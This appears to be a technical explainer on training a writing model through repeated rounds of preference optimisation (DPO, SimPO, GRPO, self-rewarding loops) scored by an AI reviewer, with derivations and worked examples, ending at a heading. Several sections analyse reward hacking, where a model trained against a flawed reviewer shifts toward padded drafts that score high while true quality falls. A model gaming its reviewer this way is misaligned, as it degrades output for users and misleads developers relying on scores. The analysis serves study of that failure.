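# Training a writing model in repeated rounds of preference optimisation with an AI reviewer

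## How the training loop works

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of texts written for the same prompt, shifting the model towards the text judged better. People can make these comparisons, or they can come from a second model that scores drafts, in which case the procedure can repeat without human involvement. In each round, a writing model produces several drafts, an AI reviewer scores them, and training makes the writing model more likely to produce text like the higher-scoring drafts. The updated model then writes the drafts for the next round. Researchers first ran such loops on chat assistants. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applied one to whole machine-learning papers, using simulated peer review to score them.

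A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by sampling one token at a time from those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many different drafts. The probability of a whole draft is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That product is tiny for a long text, so researchers use its logarithm instead. The log-probability of a draft is a sum of negative numbers, and a value closer to zero means the draft is more likely. Training changes the model's internal weights so that some drafts become more probable and others less. In the basic loop, an AI reviewer influences the writing only through these changes. Weng and colleagues' reviewer describes the strengths and weaknesses of each paper, but only the average of its scores determines which papers the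 model is trained to make more probable.

### One round, step by step

Before the first round, the writing model must be able to produce the required kind of text. Developers teach it to do this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce existing examples. CycleResearcher used published papers as its examples.

Then the model writes several drafts for each prompt. Weng and colleagues used three, *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used four, and *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used thirty. The drafts have to differ, or there is nothing to compare. Developers control how much they differ with a setting called temperature. Raising it evens out the model's probabilities, so the model chooses unlikely words more often. Pang and colleagues raised it from 0.8 to 1.3 for their third and fourth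 rounds, hoping that the model would still produce enough wrong answers after becoming good at its task.

The reviewer scores each draft, and the best and worst form a preference pair. If three drafts of a paper score 5.8, 5.1 and 4.6 out of ten, the 5.8 becomes the chosen draft, the 4.6 becomes the rejected one, and the 5.1 is discarded. The pair records neither the size of the gap nor whether the chosen draft is good, so the training step would treat a pair with scores of 5.8 and 5.7 the same way. On the conference scale that Weng and colleagues used, a 6 is near acceptance, so here the model would train towards a paper that falls a little short.

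Training on thousands of such pairs changes the model somewhat, and the changed model writes new drafts for the next round. Reusing the old drafts would take less computation, but they show the faults of the earlier model rather than the current one. Pang and colleagues compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using an answer key in place of the reviewer. Two rounds reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for one round on twice as many pairs.

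Published loops differ in where each round's training starts. Pang and colleagues, like Weng and colleagues, continued from the previous round's weights, so changes can accumulate over rounds. Xu and colleagues restarted each round from the fine-tuned model and trained it on the original human comparisons and the new pairs, so every model in their series is one training run away from the same starting point.

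### Where the loop came from

The loop developed from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual form of RLHF, reviewed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), developers first fine-tune a model on examples. People then compare pairs of its outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each output. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to train the writing model towards higher scores, with a penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model. The AI reviewer is similar to that reward model.

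In 2022 the AI company Anthropic used a method called Constitutional AI to replace some human feedback with AI feedback. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), describes how the method worked. A model criticised and revised its own answers using about 16 written principles of harmlessness, and developers fine-tuned it on the revisions. A feedback model then used one of the principles to pick the less harmful of two answers. These choices replaced human labels of harmlessness in training the reward model, while people continued to judge helpfulness.

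A year later, Rafailov and colleagues removed the reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on preference pairs. Their method used a fixed set of pairs. In iterative DPO, Xu and colleagues at Meta had the DPO-trained model write new responses, used a reward model to pick the best and worst of four, and trained the model again on those pairs. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for following instructions, the second round raised the model's win rate against OpenAI's older Davinci-003 from 50.2% to 53.6%, as judged by another language model.

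### The DPO loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. The one in DPO comes from the last phase of RLHF, which looks for the writing model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a draft, $r(x,y)$ is the draft's reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The writing model $\pi_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that it produces draft $y$ from prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually the fine-tuned model from before the first round. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the writing model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

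On paper this problem has an exact solution. It multiplies each draft's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it runs over every possible draft. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving for the reward instead:

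$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

So a model's departures from its reference imply a reward. Two drafts for the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, which cancels as soon as one subtracts one reward from the other. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of comparisons, needs only that difference: the probability that one draft beats another is $\sigma$ of the gap in reward, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. To write the resulting loss briefly, let $G(y)$ be the log-probability that a draft has gained relative to the reference model:

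$$G(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,G(y_w)-\beta\,G(y_l)\big)\right]$$

The chosen draft is $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected one is $y_l$ ("loser"), and the average now runs over the pairs. If training begins from the reference model, both gains start at zero and the loss on every pair starts at $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen draft's gain rises relative to the rejected draft's. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen draft up and that of the rejected draft down, and gives the most weight to pairs where the rejected draft has the larger gain. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

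The training loop needs a rule for choosing the reference model. Pang and colleagues reset it each round to the model from the previous round. The formula then penalises only movement within a round, so the model can move far from where it started over many rounds while incurring only a small penalty in each.

Wang and colleagues explain another weakness of this restraint in their account of work by Azar and others (2024). If one draft is certain to be preferred over the other, the loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between them without limit, and $\beta$ stops restraining the model. A pair made from two review scores treats the preference as certain because it doesn't record how close the scores were. In practice, much of the restraint comes from small learning rates and a limited number of steps.

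### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model altogether. They work with a draft's average log-probability per token,

$$\ell(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the draft. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell(y_w)-\beta\,\ell(y_l)-\gamma\big)\right]$$

Here $\beta$ only scales the difference between the two averages and no longer controls the penalty for departing from a reference model. The new symbol $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen draft should lead the rejected one. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5, though two of their four main settings used margins just outside that range.

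One reason for dropping the reference model was that training ran about 20% faster and used about 10% less memory without it. The other was that DPO rewards a change in probability relative to the reference model, while the model writes using only its own probabilities. DPO can therefore count a pair as correctly ranked even when the model still gives the chosen draft a lower probability than the rejected one. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen draft had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

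The division by length and the margin $\gamma$ both matter. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, SimPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. This is the share of comparisons won against a baseline model, corrected for judges' preference for long answers. Without the division by length, the win rate was 11.9% and the text became long and repetitive. As Meng and colleagues raised $\gamma$, the trained model ranked unseen pairs more accurately, but its win rate first rose and then fell, and the average log-probability of the chosen drafts decreased.

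Meng and colleagues measured little movement away from the starting model, which they attribute to small learning rates, varied data and the robustness of language models. They concede that a model could, in principle, reach a low SimPO loss while its text degenerates. Their experiments made a single pass with no further rounds. Weng and colleagues chose SimPO to save computation and used it in repeated rounds, so the same safeguards have to work in every round.

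### A worked example, and the NLL term

In the earlier pair, the 5.8 draft is chosen and the 4.6 draft is rejected. The writing model might give the chosen draft an average log-probability of −1.10 per token and the rejected draft −1.05, so it assigns a slightly higher average to the worse draft. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is then 2 × (−1.10) − 2 × (−1.05) − 0.5 = −0.6, and the loss is about 1.04.

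Training now lowers the loss, which can happen in more than one way. The table shows two possible outcomes, and its last column adds a term explained below.

| | Chosen draft | Rejected draft | SimPO loss | With NLL term (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1.10 | −1.05 | 1.04 | 2.14 |
| Outcome A | −1.00 | −1.30 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| Outcome B | −1.30 | −1.60 | 0.64 | 1.94 |

In outcome A the chosen draft has become more likely, as intended. In outcome B it has become less likely than it was at the start, but the loss is the same because the formula uses only the gap of 0.30. The draft's average log-probability per token has fallen from −1.10 to −1.30, which lowers the typical token probability from 33% to 27%. Over 1,000 tokens, this makes the whole draft $e^{200}$ times less likely. Since probabilities sum to one, the lost probability goes to drafts outside the pair, which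 the reviewer may never have seen.

SimPO keeps pushing the chosen and rejected drafts apart even after the model ranks them correctly. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) points out that this continues until the chosen draft leads by at least $\gamma/\beta$, here 0.25 per token. Strictly, the push is still at half its maximum at that point and fades gradually from there.

The usual remedy is to add a negative log-likelihood term, or NLL term, which is simply the loss from supervised fine-tuning applied to the chosen draft:

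$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}$ is the DPO or SimPO loss and $\lambda$ is a weight. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is 1.64 for outcome A and 1.94 for outcome B, so training now favours A. The added term doesn't guarantee that training will avoid B, because B still has a lower loss than the starting point. In this example, $\lambda$ would have to be about 2 for the fall in the chosen draft's probability to cancel the gain from the wider gap.

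Pang and colleagues introduced the combination for their maths loop. After one round, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved 73.1% of the GSM8K test problems with the NLL term and 61.8% without it. Their plots of log-probability show outcome B in a real model. Under plain DPO, the chosen solutions became less likely as training went on, while the gap between them and the rejected ones kept widening. With the NLL term, the chosen solutions became more likely. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions first and then running plain DPO gave 60.3%. Training on the chosen solutions alone gave 65.2%, but also made the rejected solutions more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that DPO teaches a model to tell good responses from bad ones, while the NLL term teaches it to generate good ones.

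That evidence comes from problems with a right answer. *AIPO* (2024) applied the term to general instructions, on the grounds that rapid changes in a model's output may be unstable, and Weng and colleagues applied it to papers. Their formula, as printed, sums the tokens' log-probabilities, whereas Pang and colleagues average them. The same $\lambda$ would therefore give the term far more weight for a paper of many thousand tokens than for a short answer.

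### Who does the reviewing

The simplest arrangement is to keep the reviewer fixed. Xu and colleagues used an existing reward model, and Weng and colleagues trained their reviewer once, on real conference reviews, before the loop began. A fixed reviewer applies the same standard in every round, so scores from round one and round three are at least comparable. However, according to Wang and colleagues, researchers at Google described such reward models as going stale, because they learn from the early model's output and the writing model's text becomes less and less like it as training continues.

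Alternatively, the writing model can review itself. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompted the model under training to grade each of its own responses out of five, three times, and averaged the grades. They argued that a frozen reviewer cannot improve, whereas this one changes whenever the writer does. Its grading standard changes too, so a higher grade in a later round may reflect better writing or a more lenient grader, and any fault that the model cannot recognise in its own text is not penalised. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, also trains the model's judging directly. The same model judges its own judgements, and the better ones become training data.

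A third option is to retrain a separate reviewer between rounds on fresh evidence. Anthropic did this in its 2022 work on RLHF. According to Wang and colleagues, it collected new human feedback on its deployed models and retrained both the reward models and the writing models about once a week, and crowdworkers who compared the results rated them considerably higher. Retraining on new human feedback is the most direct way to keep the reviewer from going stale, but it brings back the human labour that an AI reviewer was supposed to save.

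### Rounds and continuous reinforcement learning

In all these loops, the writing model produces a large batch of drafts and then trains on that batch for many steps, while the drafts get older. Pang and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 steps per round. Reinforcement learning can use much newer drafts. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. In the version Wang and colleagues describe, the model writes a group of drafts for each prompt, the drafts receive rewards, and the model takes a single training step before writing new drafts.

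GRPO needs no pairs. It gives every draft in the group an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the draft's reward and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Every token in a draft with a positive advantage becomes likelier, and every token in a draft with a negative one less likely. A cap limits how much any single token's probability can usefully change in one update, and a separate penalty holds the model near a reference model, though several later variants leave that penalty out. For the scores 5.8, 5.1 and 4.6 the advantages are about +1.29, −0.14 and −1.15. The middle draft now counts for something. The absolute size of the gaps still does not: scores of 5.21, 5.14 and 5.09 would give the same three advantages, so a reviewer's hair's-breadth distinctions can carry as much weight as its firm ones.

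Some methods fall between training in rounds and fully online methods such as GRPO. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes online DPO, which keeps the DPO loss but draws new pairs from the current model during training and ranks them with a reward model. These methods differ in how often the reviewer judges new drafts from the current model. Training in rounds typically involves only a few rounds, and developers can stop after each one to read the drafts and compare the saved models. A GRPO run may take hundreds of steps, with new drafts at each, so results at "step 200" and "round 3" do not reflect the same amount of optimisation against the reviewer.

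## What mathematical analysis predicts about repeated rounds

A few lines of algebra show how much optimisation several rounds of DPO add up to. If every round reached the exact solution from which the DPO loss is derived, repeating a round would apply the same reweighting to the drafts again. The outcome depends on whether the reference model changes between rounds and whether the reviewer does.

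### When the reference model moves

Suppose the reviewer gives a draft the same score $r(x,y)$ in every round, training reaches the exact solution each time, and developers reset the reference to the latest model, as Pang and colleagues did. Let $\pi_t$ be the writing model after $t$ rounds, with $\pi_0$ the original. One round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x)\propto\pi_t(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\propto$ leaves out the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The next round starts from a model that already contains one factor of $e^{r/\beta}$ and adds another. After $T$ rounds,

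$$\pi_T(y|x)\propto\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training for $T$ rounds at $\beta$ produces the same model as a single round at $\beta/T$, so three rounds at $\beta=0.3$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta=0.1$. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) derives this for image generators, but the algebra is the same for text. As $T$ grows, the model ends up producing only the highest-scoring outputs, including any that the reviewer scored too highly by mistake.

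If the reference stays at the original model, the effects of repeated rounds don't compound, because every round has the same solution, $\pi_0 e^{r/\beta}$, and a model that reaches it stops changing. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes a fixed reference as keeping the search inside a ball around the original model. Consistent with this, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that personality traits stopped growing over DPO cycles when each cycle restarted from the initial model. One compromise is to use a moving average of past models as the reference, which slows the compounding but doesn't end it.

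### A worked example

In an example with $\beta=1$, a prompt has three possible drafts. The original model writes a plain draft 90% of the time, a polished one 9% of the time and a padded one 1% of the time. The reviewer scores them 0, 1 and 2, but their true quality is 0, 1 and −1. The reviewer therefore correctly prefers the polished draft to the plain one, but ranks the padded draft highest when it is the worst. Each round multiplies the three probabilities by 1, $e$ and $e^2$ respectively, then rescales them so they sum to 1.

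| Rounds | Plain | Polished | Padded | Mean reviewer score | Mean true quality | Correlation of score and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.06 | −0.41 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 1.46 | −0.33 | −0.71 |

The first round raises average quality. The probability of padded drafts grows fastest in proportional terms from the start, but these drafts are still so rare that the growth in polished drafts outweighs them. By the third round, most drafts are padded and average quality is well below where it began. The reviewer's score rises every round, and it rises most in the rounds where quality falls.

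A short formula explains both columns. Treat the number of rounds $t$ as continuous and let $q$ be true quality. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[q]=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(q,r)$$

The covariance on the right is positive when, among the drafts the model currently writes, higher-scored ones tend to be better. Tomihari and Sato (2026) prove a version of this in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, where the reward is the model's own log-probability. The same calculation works for any fixed reward. With $r$ in place of $q$, the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative, so the mean score the reviewer gives cannot fall, however bad the reviewer is.

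Testing this reviewer against human judgement on the original model's drafts would have given a respectable correlation of 0.58, yet the last column of the table shows the correlation turning negative in later rounds. The reviewer's score for any given draft stays the same. The correlation falls because training shifts the mixture of drafts in the direction of the reviewer's worst error.

A stronger restraint only delays this. With $\beta=2$, quality would be 0.14 after two rounds, 0.06 after four and −0.33 after six. Keeping the original reference at $\beta=1$ would hold quality at 0.14 for any number of rounds, but only because the example's $\beta$ happens to be a good one. The best $\beta$ would be about 0.82, and finding it requires some measure of true quality.

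The KL penalty also gives little warning, because it measures each round's divergence only from that round's reference model. The three rounds in the table diverge from their references by 0.12, 0.28 and 0.30, which sum to 0.71 before rounding, but the final model diverges from the original by 2.49.

According to a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), mean quality changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem covers methods that choose among finished drafts, such as best-of-n selection, which generates n drafts and keeps the one that the reviewer scores highest. It also covers the exponential reweighting used here.

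As stated, the theorem is too broad, because it lets true quality depend on the reviewer's score in any way. It fails if we add a fourth kind of draft, a brilliant one with a starting probability of one in a million, a score of 3 and a quality of 2. Mean quality still peaks after the first round and drops below −0.8 by the fifth, but it is positive again by the ninth, as brilliant drafts displace padded ones. For this kind of reweighting, mean quality is guaranteed to change direction at most once over the rounds if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Real reviewers may not satisfy that condition, though a developer who saw quality collapse in round three would be unlikely to continue to round nine.

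*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) uses the same algebra to prove that iterative DPO with a reset reference moves steadily closer to the optimal model implied by the source of the preferences. This improves the model if the preferences are sound, but a reviewer that favours padding will steadily move it towards padded writing.

### How far real training follows the formula

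The derivation assumes that pairs are labelled according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which a draft that scores one point higher wins 73% of comparisons. DPO training infers the size of the gap from how often the lower-scored draft wins. If a loop always marks the higher-scored draft as chosen, the lower-scored draft never wins, and $\beta$ no longer restrains the model. If the pairs covered all three drafts in the example, one exact round would put all the probability on the padded one. Real training stops long before that, at a point that neither formula specifies.

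*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) directly tests whether resetting the reference each round is equivalent to keeping the original reference and using $\beta/i$ in round $i$, as it should be in theory. In the experiment, the shrinking $\beta$ did better than a constant one, but resetting did better still. Resets evidently do something besides weakening the restraint, and in this case it helped. The compounding formula is therefore better evidence about which direction the model moves over repeated rounds than about how far it moves.

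The formula reweights every possible draft, but training can only learn from drafts that the model actually writes. With three drafts per prompt, the original model in the example would produce a padded draft for about 3% of prompts. After one exact round the figure would be 17%, and after two it would be 59%, so the reviewer's mistake would affect few prompts at first and then most of them. Because training depends on what the model samples, new rounds can also achieve things that longer training on old drafts cannot. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) notes, for rewards in general, that extra passes over stored drafts fit the same target, while a fresh round changes what the model samples next. Repetition helps most when good drafts are rare but possible, since reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero.

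SimPO, which Weng and colleagues used for CycleResearcher, has no reference model, so the result doesn't carry over directly. If SimPO's pairs were labelled in Bradley–Terry proportions and the margin $\gamma$ were zero, the exact solution would make a draft's average log-probability per token equal to $r/\beta$ plus a constant for the prompt. This target doesn't depend on the original model, so a second round with the same reviewer would have the same target and nothing would compound, but nothing would keep the model near its starting point either. If the higher-scoring draft always wins, the loss again has no finite solution. Changes to the model still accumulate over rounds of SimPO because the weights carry over. The amount depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the NLL term, and can't be determined by mathematics alone.

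Experiments on real models have found rises followed by falls. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, saw this pattern in iterative DPO and tried to prevent the fall by merging past models into the reference model.

### When the model rewards itself

The compounding result needs a fixed reviewer, which the self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues lacks. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, set out to explain why such loops improve instead of degenerating. They replace the model's written grade with a quantity that is easier to analyse, the log-probability that the current model gives to the draft:

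$$r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y|x)$$

In each round, the model writes two drafts for each of $n$ sampled prompts. Training then fits $\beta$ times the difference between the two drafts' gains to the difference between their self-rewards. This squared-error variant of DPO uses the size of the self-reward difference, which ordinary DPO ignores.

Fu and colleagues multiply the KL penalty by $1/\beta$ in their stated objective, but their loss and proofs correspond to a penalty multiplied by $\beta$. The formulas below follow the proofs and the usual DPO convention, so a small $\beta$ means a weak penalty.

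Putting the self-reward into the exact solution gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x)\propto\pi_t(y|x)\,e^{\log\pi_t(y|x)/\beta}=\pi_t(y|x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

Each round raises the model's probabilities to a power and rescales them. After $T$ rounds the total power is $(1+1/\beta)^T$, so with $\beta=1$ it is 2, 4 and 8 after the first three rounds. A fixed reviewer would change the gaps between the drafts' log-probabilities by the same amount each round, whereas this one widens them by more as the model grows more confident. Raising probabilities to a positive power preserves their order, so the ranking of the drafts never changes, and the original model's most probable draft remains the most probable after any number of exact rounds.

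The main theorems concern how reliably training on a limited sample achieves this sharpening. They rest on what Fu and colleagues call the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)|x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the draft that the model after $t$ rounds finds most probable for prompt $x$. A model that gives its top draft half the probability on every prompt has a condition number of 2. A model that spreads its probability thinly has a large one.

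For a single round, Fu and colleagues prove a lower bound on failure, which they define as ending up with a model that gives its own top draft a probability of at most one half. There are hard cases in which, for any training method, the share of prompts where this happens is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose among. A diffuse starting model needs a sample at least comparable in size to its condition number. That is a severe demand for long texts. If a model's most probable 1,000-token draft has an average token probability of 90%, its condition number exceeds $10^{45}$. The bound describes a worst case, so it doesn't imply that every such model will fail.

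For $T$ rounds they prove an upper bound. Writing $m$ for their margin, to keep it apart from SimPO's $\gamma$, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the chance that the final model gives its top draft a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most

$$\frac{F+S_T}{m\,\delta\sqrt{n}},\quad\text{where}\quad F=\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\quad\text{and}\quad S_T=\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}$$

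The starting model's condition number appears only in $S_T$, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n=10{,}000$ and $c=0.01$, each extra round divides $S_T$ by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration lets a model overcome a poor start, and that the remaining error floor, $F$, does not depend on the starting model.

The bound requires three assumptions. Realisability means the exact solution is among the models training can reach. The minimum confidence $c$, which must be above zero, is the lowest probability the model gives its top draft on any prompt in any round. The margin $m$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top draft and the runner-up, also across all prompts and rounds. Both constants are likely to be tiny for a long document, where the two most probable versions may differ by a comma.

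The definition of $c$ also undermines the conclusion. It includes round 0, so the original model gives its top draft a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt, and $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The fading term is then no larger than the floor even when $T=1$, so more rounds can at most halve the bound. Since $1/\sqrt{c}$ is at least $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$, a poor start also raises the floor, which more rounds cannot lower. Fu and colleagues present the loop's stability as a derived result, but a positive $c$ already caps the condition number at $1/c$ in every round.

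The theorem also requires $\beta$ to be no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 prompts that is around 0.01, ignoring constants, and an exact round would raise every probability to the power of 101. A draft twice as likely as its rival before the round would be $2^{101}$ times as likely after it, a far larger change than the cautious updates practitioners use.

### Confidence or quality

Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the model comes to give high probability to the draft it already ranks highest. The bound doesn't measure how good that draft is. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't aim to fit any outside preference. They describe a later stage of efficient learning in which performance improves with sample size, but they still measure performance as the probability the model gives to the draft it ranks highest.

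In the three-draft example, one exact round of this self-reward at $\beta=1$ raises the plain draft's probability from 0.90 to 0.99. The padded draft nearly disappears, but so does the polished one, which lowers mean quality from 0.08 to 0.01 even though the round succeeds by the theorem's standard.

Making a model more confident improves quality when its more probable outputs also tend to be better, and Tomihari and Sato give the exact condition in a covariance formula. They tested it on competition mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, sampling from its probabilities raised to the fourth power, which corresponds to one exact round at $\beta=1/3$. Accuracy rose from 50.8% to 71.4% without any outside reward. A version of the model with random weights also became more confident under the same procedure, but it got every problem wrong before and after. When Tomihari and Sato constructed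 artificial rewards with varying relations to the model's log-probability, the gains grew roughly in line with the covariance and became losses when it was negative.

Analyses of related rewards reach similar conclusions. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed rewards that a model derives from its own confidence or from agreement among its answers. They found that all of these rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences, which helps when confidence matches correctness and fails badly when it doesn't. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, studied the agreement reward on a single problem and proved that, with too little exploration, almost every run settles on whichever answer was most common at the start. Exploration here means any added term that keeps the model's answers varied. A term that treats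 all answers alike can keep a correct minority answer among the samples but cannot make it more common than a wrong majority answer. In their experiment on competition mathematics, a bonus for rare answers preserved more correct answers among the samples but lowered the accuracy of a single attempt.

Mathematics suits self-reward because a competent model's most probable answer is often the right one. There is less reason to expect a model's most probable paper to be the best, since it is merely the most typical. The theorem also does not determine what happens in the loop that Yuan and colleagues ran, because their model graded its drafts in response to a prompt and so could rank an improbable draft above a probable one. CycleResearcher's separate reviewer can do the same. The improbable draft it ranks highest may be polished or padded, depending on how well its scores track the judgement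 of human reviewers.

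## How closely AI reviewers agree with human reviewers

Weng and colleagues trained their reviewer, CycleReviewer, to score papers by imitating published peer reviews. They tested it by comparing its scores with those of human reviewers on papers outside its training data.

### Building CycleReviewer

The training data, Review-5k, come from the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that publishes its submissions, reviews and decisions. The dataset contains 4,991 papers and more than 16,000 reviews. Each review has a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, along with scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and the paper overall. Weng and colleagues used 4,189 papers for training and 782 for testing.

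CycleReviewer is Mistral-Large-2, a general language model with 123 billion parameters, fine-tuned for 12 passes over the training papers. Given the text of a paper, it writes several reviews in order from the harshest reviewer to the kindest, each with an overall score from 1 to 10. The fixed order makes the model produce a range of opinions. It then writes a senior reviewer's summary and recommends acceptance or rejection. The final score is the average of the simulated reviewers' overall scores. For example, scores of 5, 5 and 6 average 5.33. This scale is finer than that of any single reviewer, so fewer drafts tie.

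### Measuring error without a true score

A paper's true quality is unknown, so Weng and colleagues use a proxy error. They compare one human reviewer's score with the mean score of the paper's other reviewers, which stands in for the truth, and then compare CycleReviewer's score with the same mean. The table gives the average absolute error, the average squared error, and the share of papers on which each reviewer's verdict matched the conference's decision.

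| Reviewer | Squared error | Absolute error | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 2.34 | 1.16 | 75.40% |
| CycleReviewer | 1.43 | 0.92 | 74.24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.02 | 1.34 | 50.98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.44 | 1.53 | 53.06% |
| GLM-4 | 4.45 | 1.81 | 49.49% |
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 4.62 | 1.83 | 45.11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.40 | 2.23 | 48.05% |
| GPT-4o | 6.61 | 2.24 | 52.58% |

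CycleReviewer's scores were closer to the stand-in score than a single human reviewer's were, and its verdicts were almost as accurate. Weng and colleagues report a 26.89% reduction in absolute error, but a drop from 1.16 to 0.92 is about 21%. The accuracy comparison favours human reviewers because each reviewer's score was part of the evidence for the decision.

The six general models were given instructions but not trained on reviews, and all of them had larger errors than a single human. The accuracy of their verdicts was close to chance. For four of the six, macro F1, a second measure that weighs accepted and rejected papers equally, was almost exactly what a model would get by giving every paper the same verdict. The figures also imply that the conference accepted about half of the test papers.

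The stand-in is noisy, since it averages only a few opinions. For squared error this does no harm to comparisons. Let $s$ be the score under test, $q$ the paper's true quality and $m$ the mean of the other reviewers. If those reviewers are right on average and their errors are independent of $s$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s-m)^2\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[(s-q)^2\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[(m-q)^2\right]$$

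The stand-in's error is the same whichever score is under test, so it cancels when we subtract one reviewer's error from another's. If each paper has three equally noisy reviewers, the human figure of 2.34 is made up of 1.56 from the reviewer under test and 0.78 from the stand-in. Subtracting 0.78 from CycleReviewer's 1.43 leaves 0.65, less than half of the human reviewer's 1.56.

The headline comparison uses absolute errors, which don't cancel in this way. Suppose a paper's true quality is 6 and the stand-in is equally likely to be 5 or 7. A reviewer who correctly gives a 6 is always 1 away from the stand-in. A reviewer who gives a 7 is either 2 away or matches it exactly, which also averages 1. The squared errors average 1 for the first reviewer and 2 for the second, so the more accurate reviewer scores better on that measure.

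The independence assumption is doubtful. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) points out that ICLR reviewers typically revise their scores towards a consensus during discussion. If the data contain revised scores, a single human reviewer looks more accurate than one who scored alone would. Reviewers may also share tastes, such as a liking for polished prose, and proxy error counts a shared taste as part of a paper's quality.

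### Could a model win by guessing the average?

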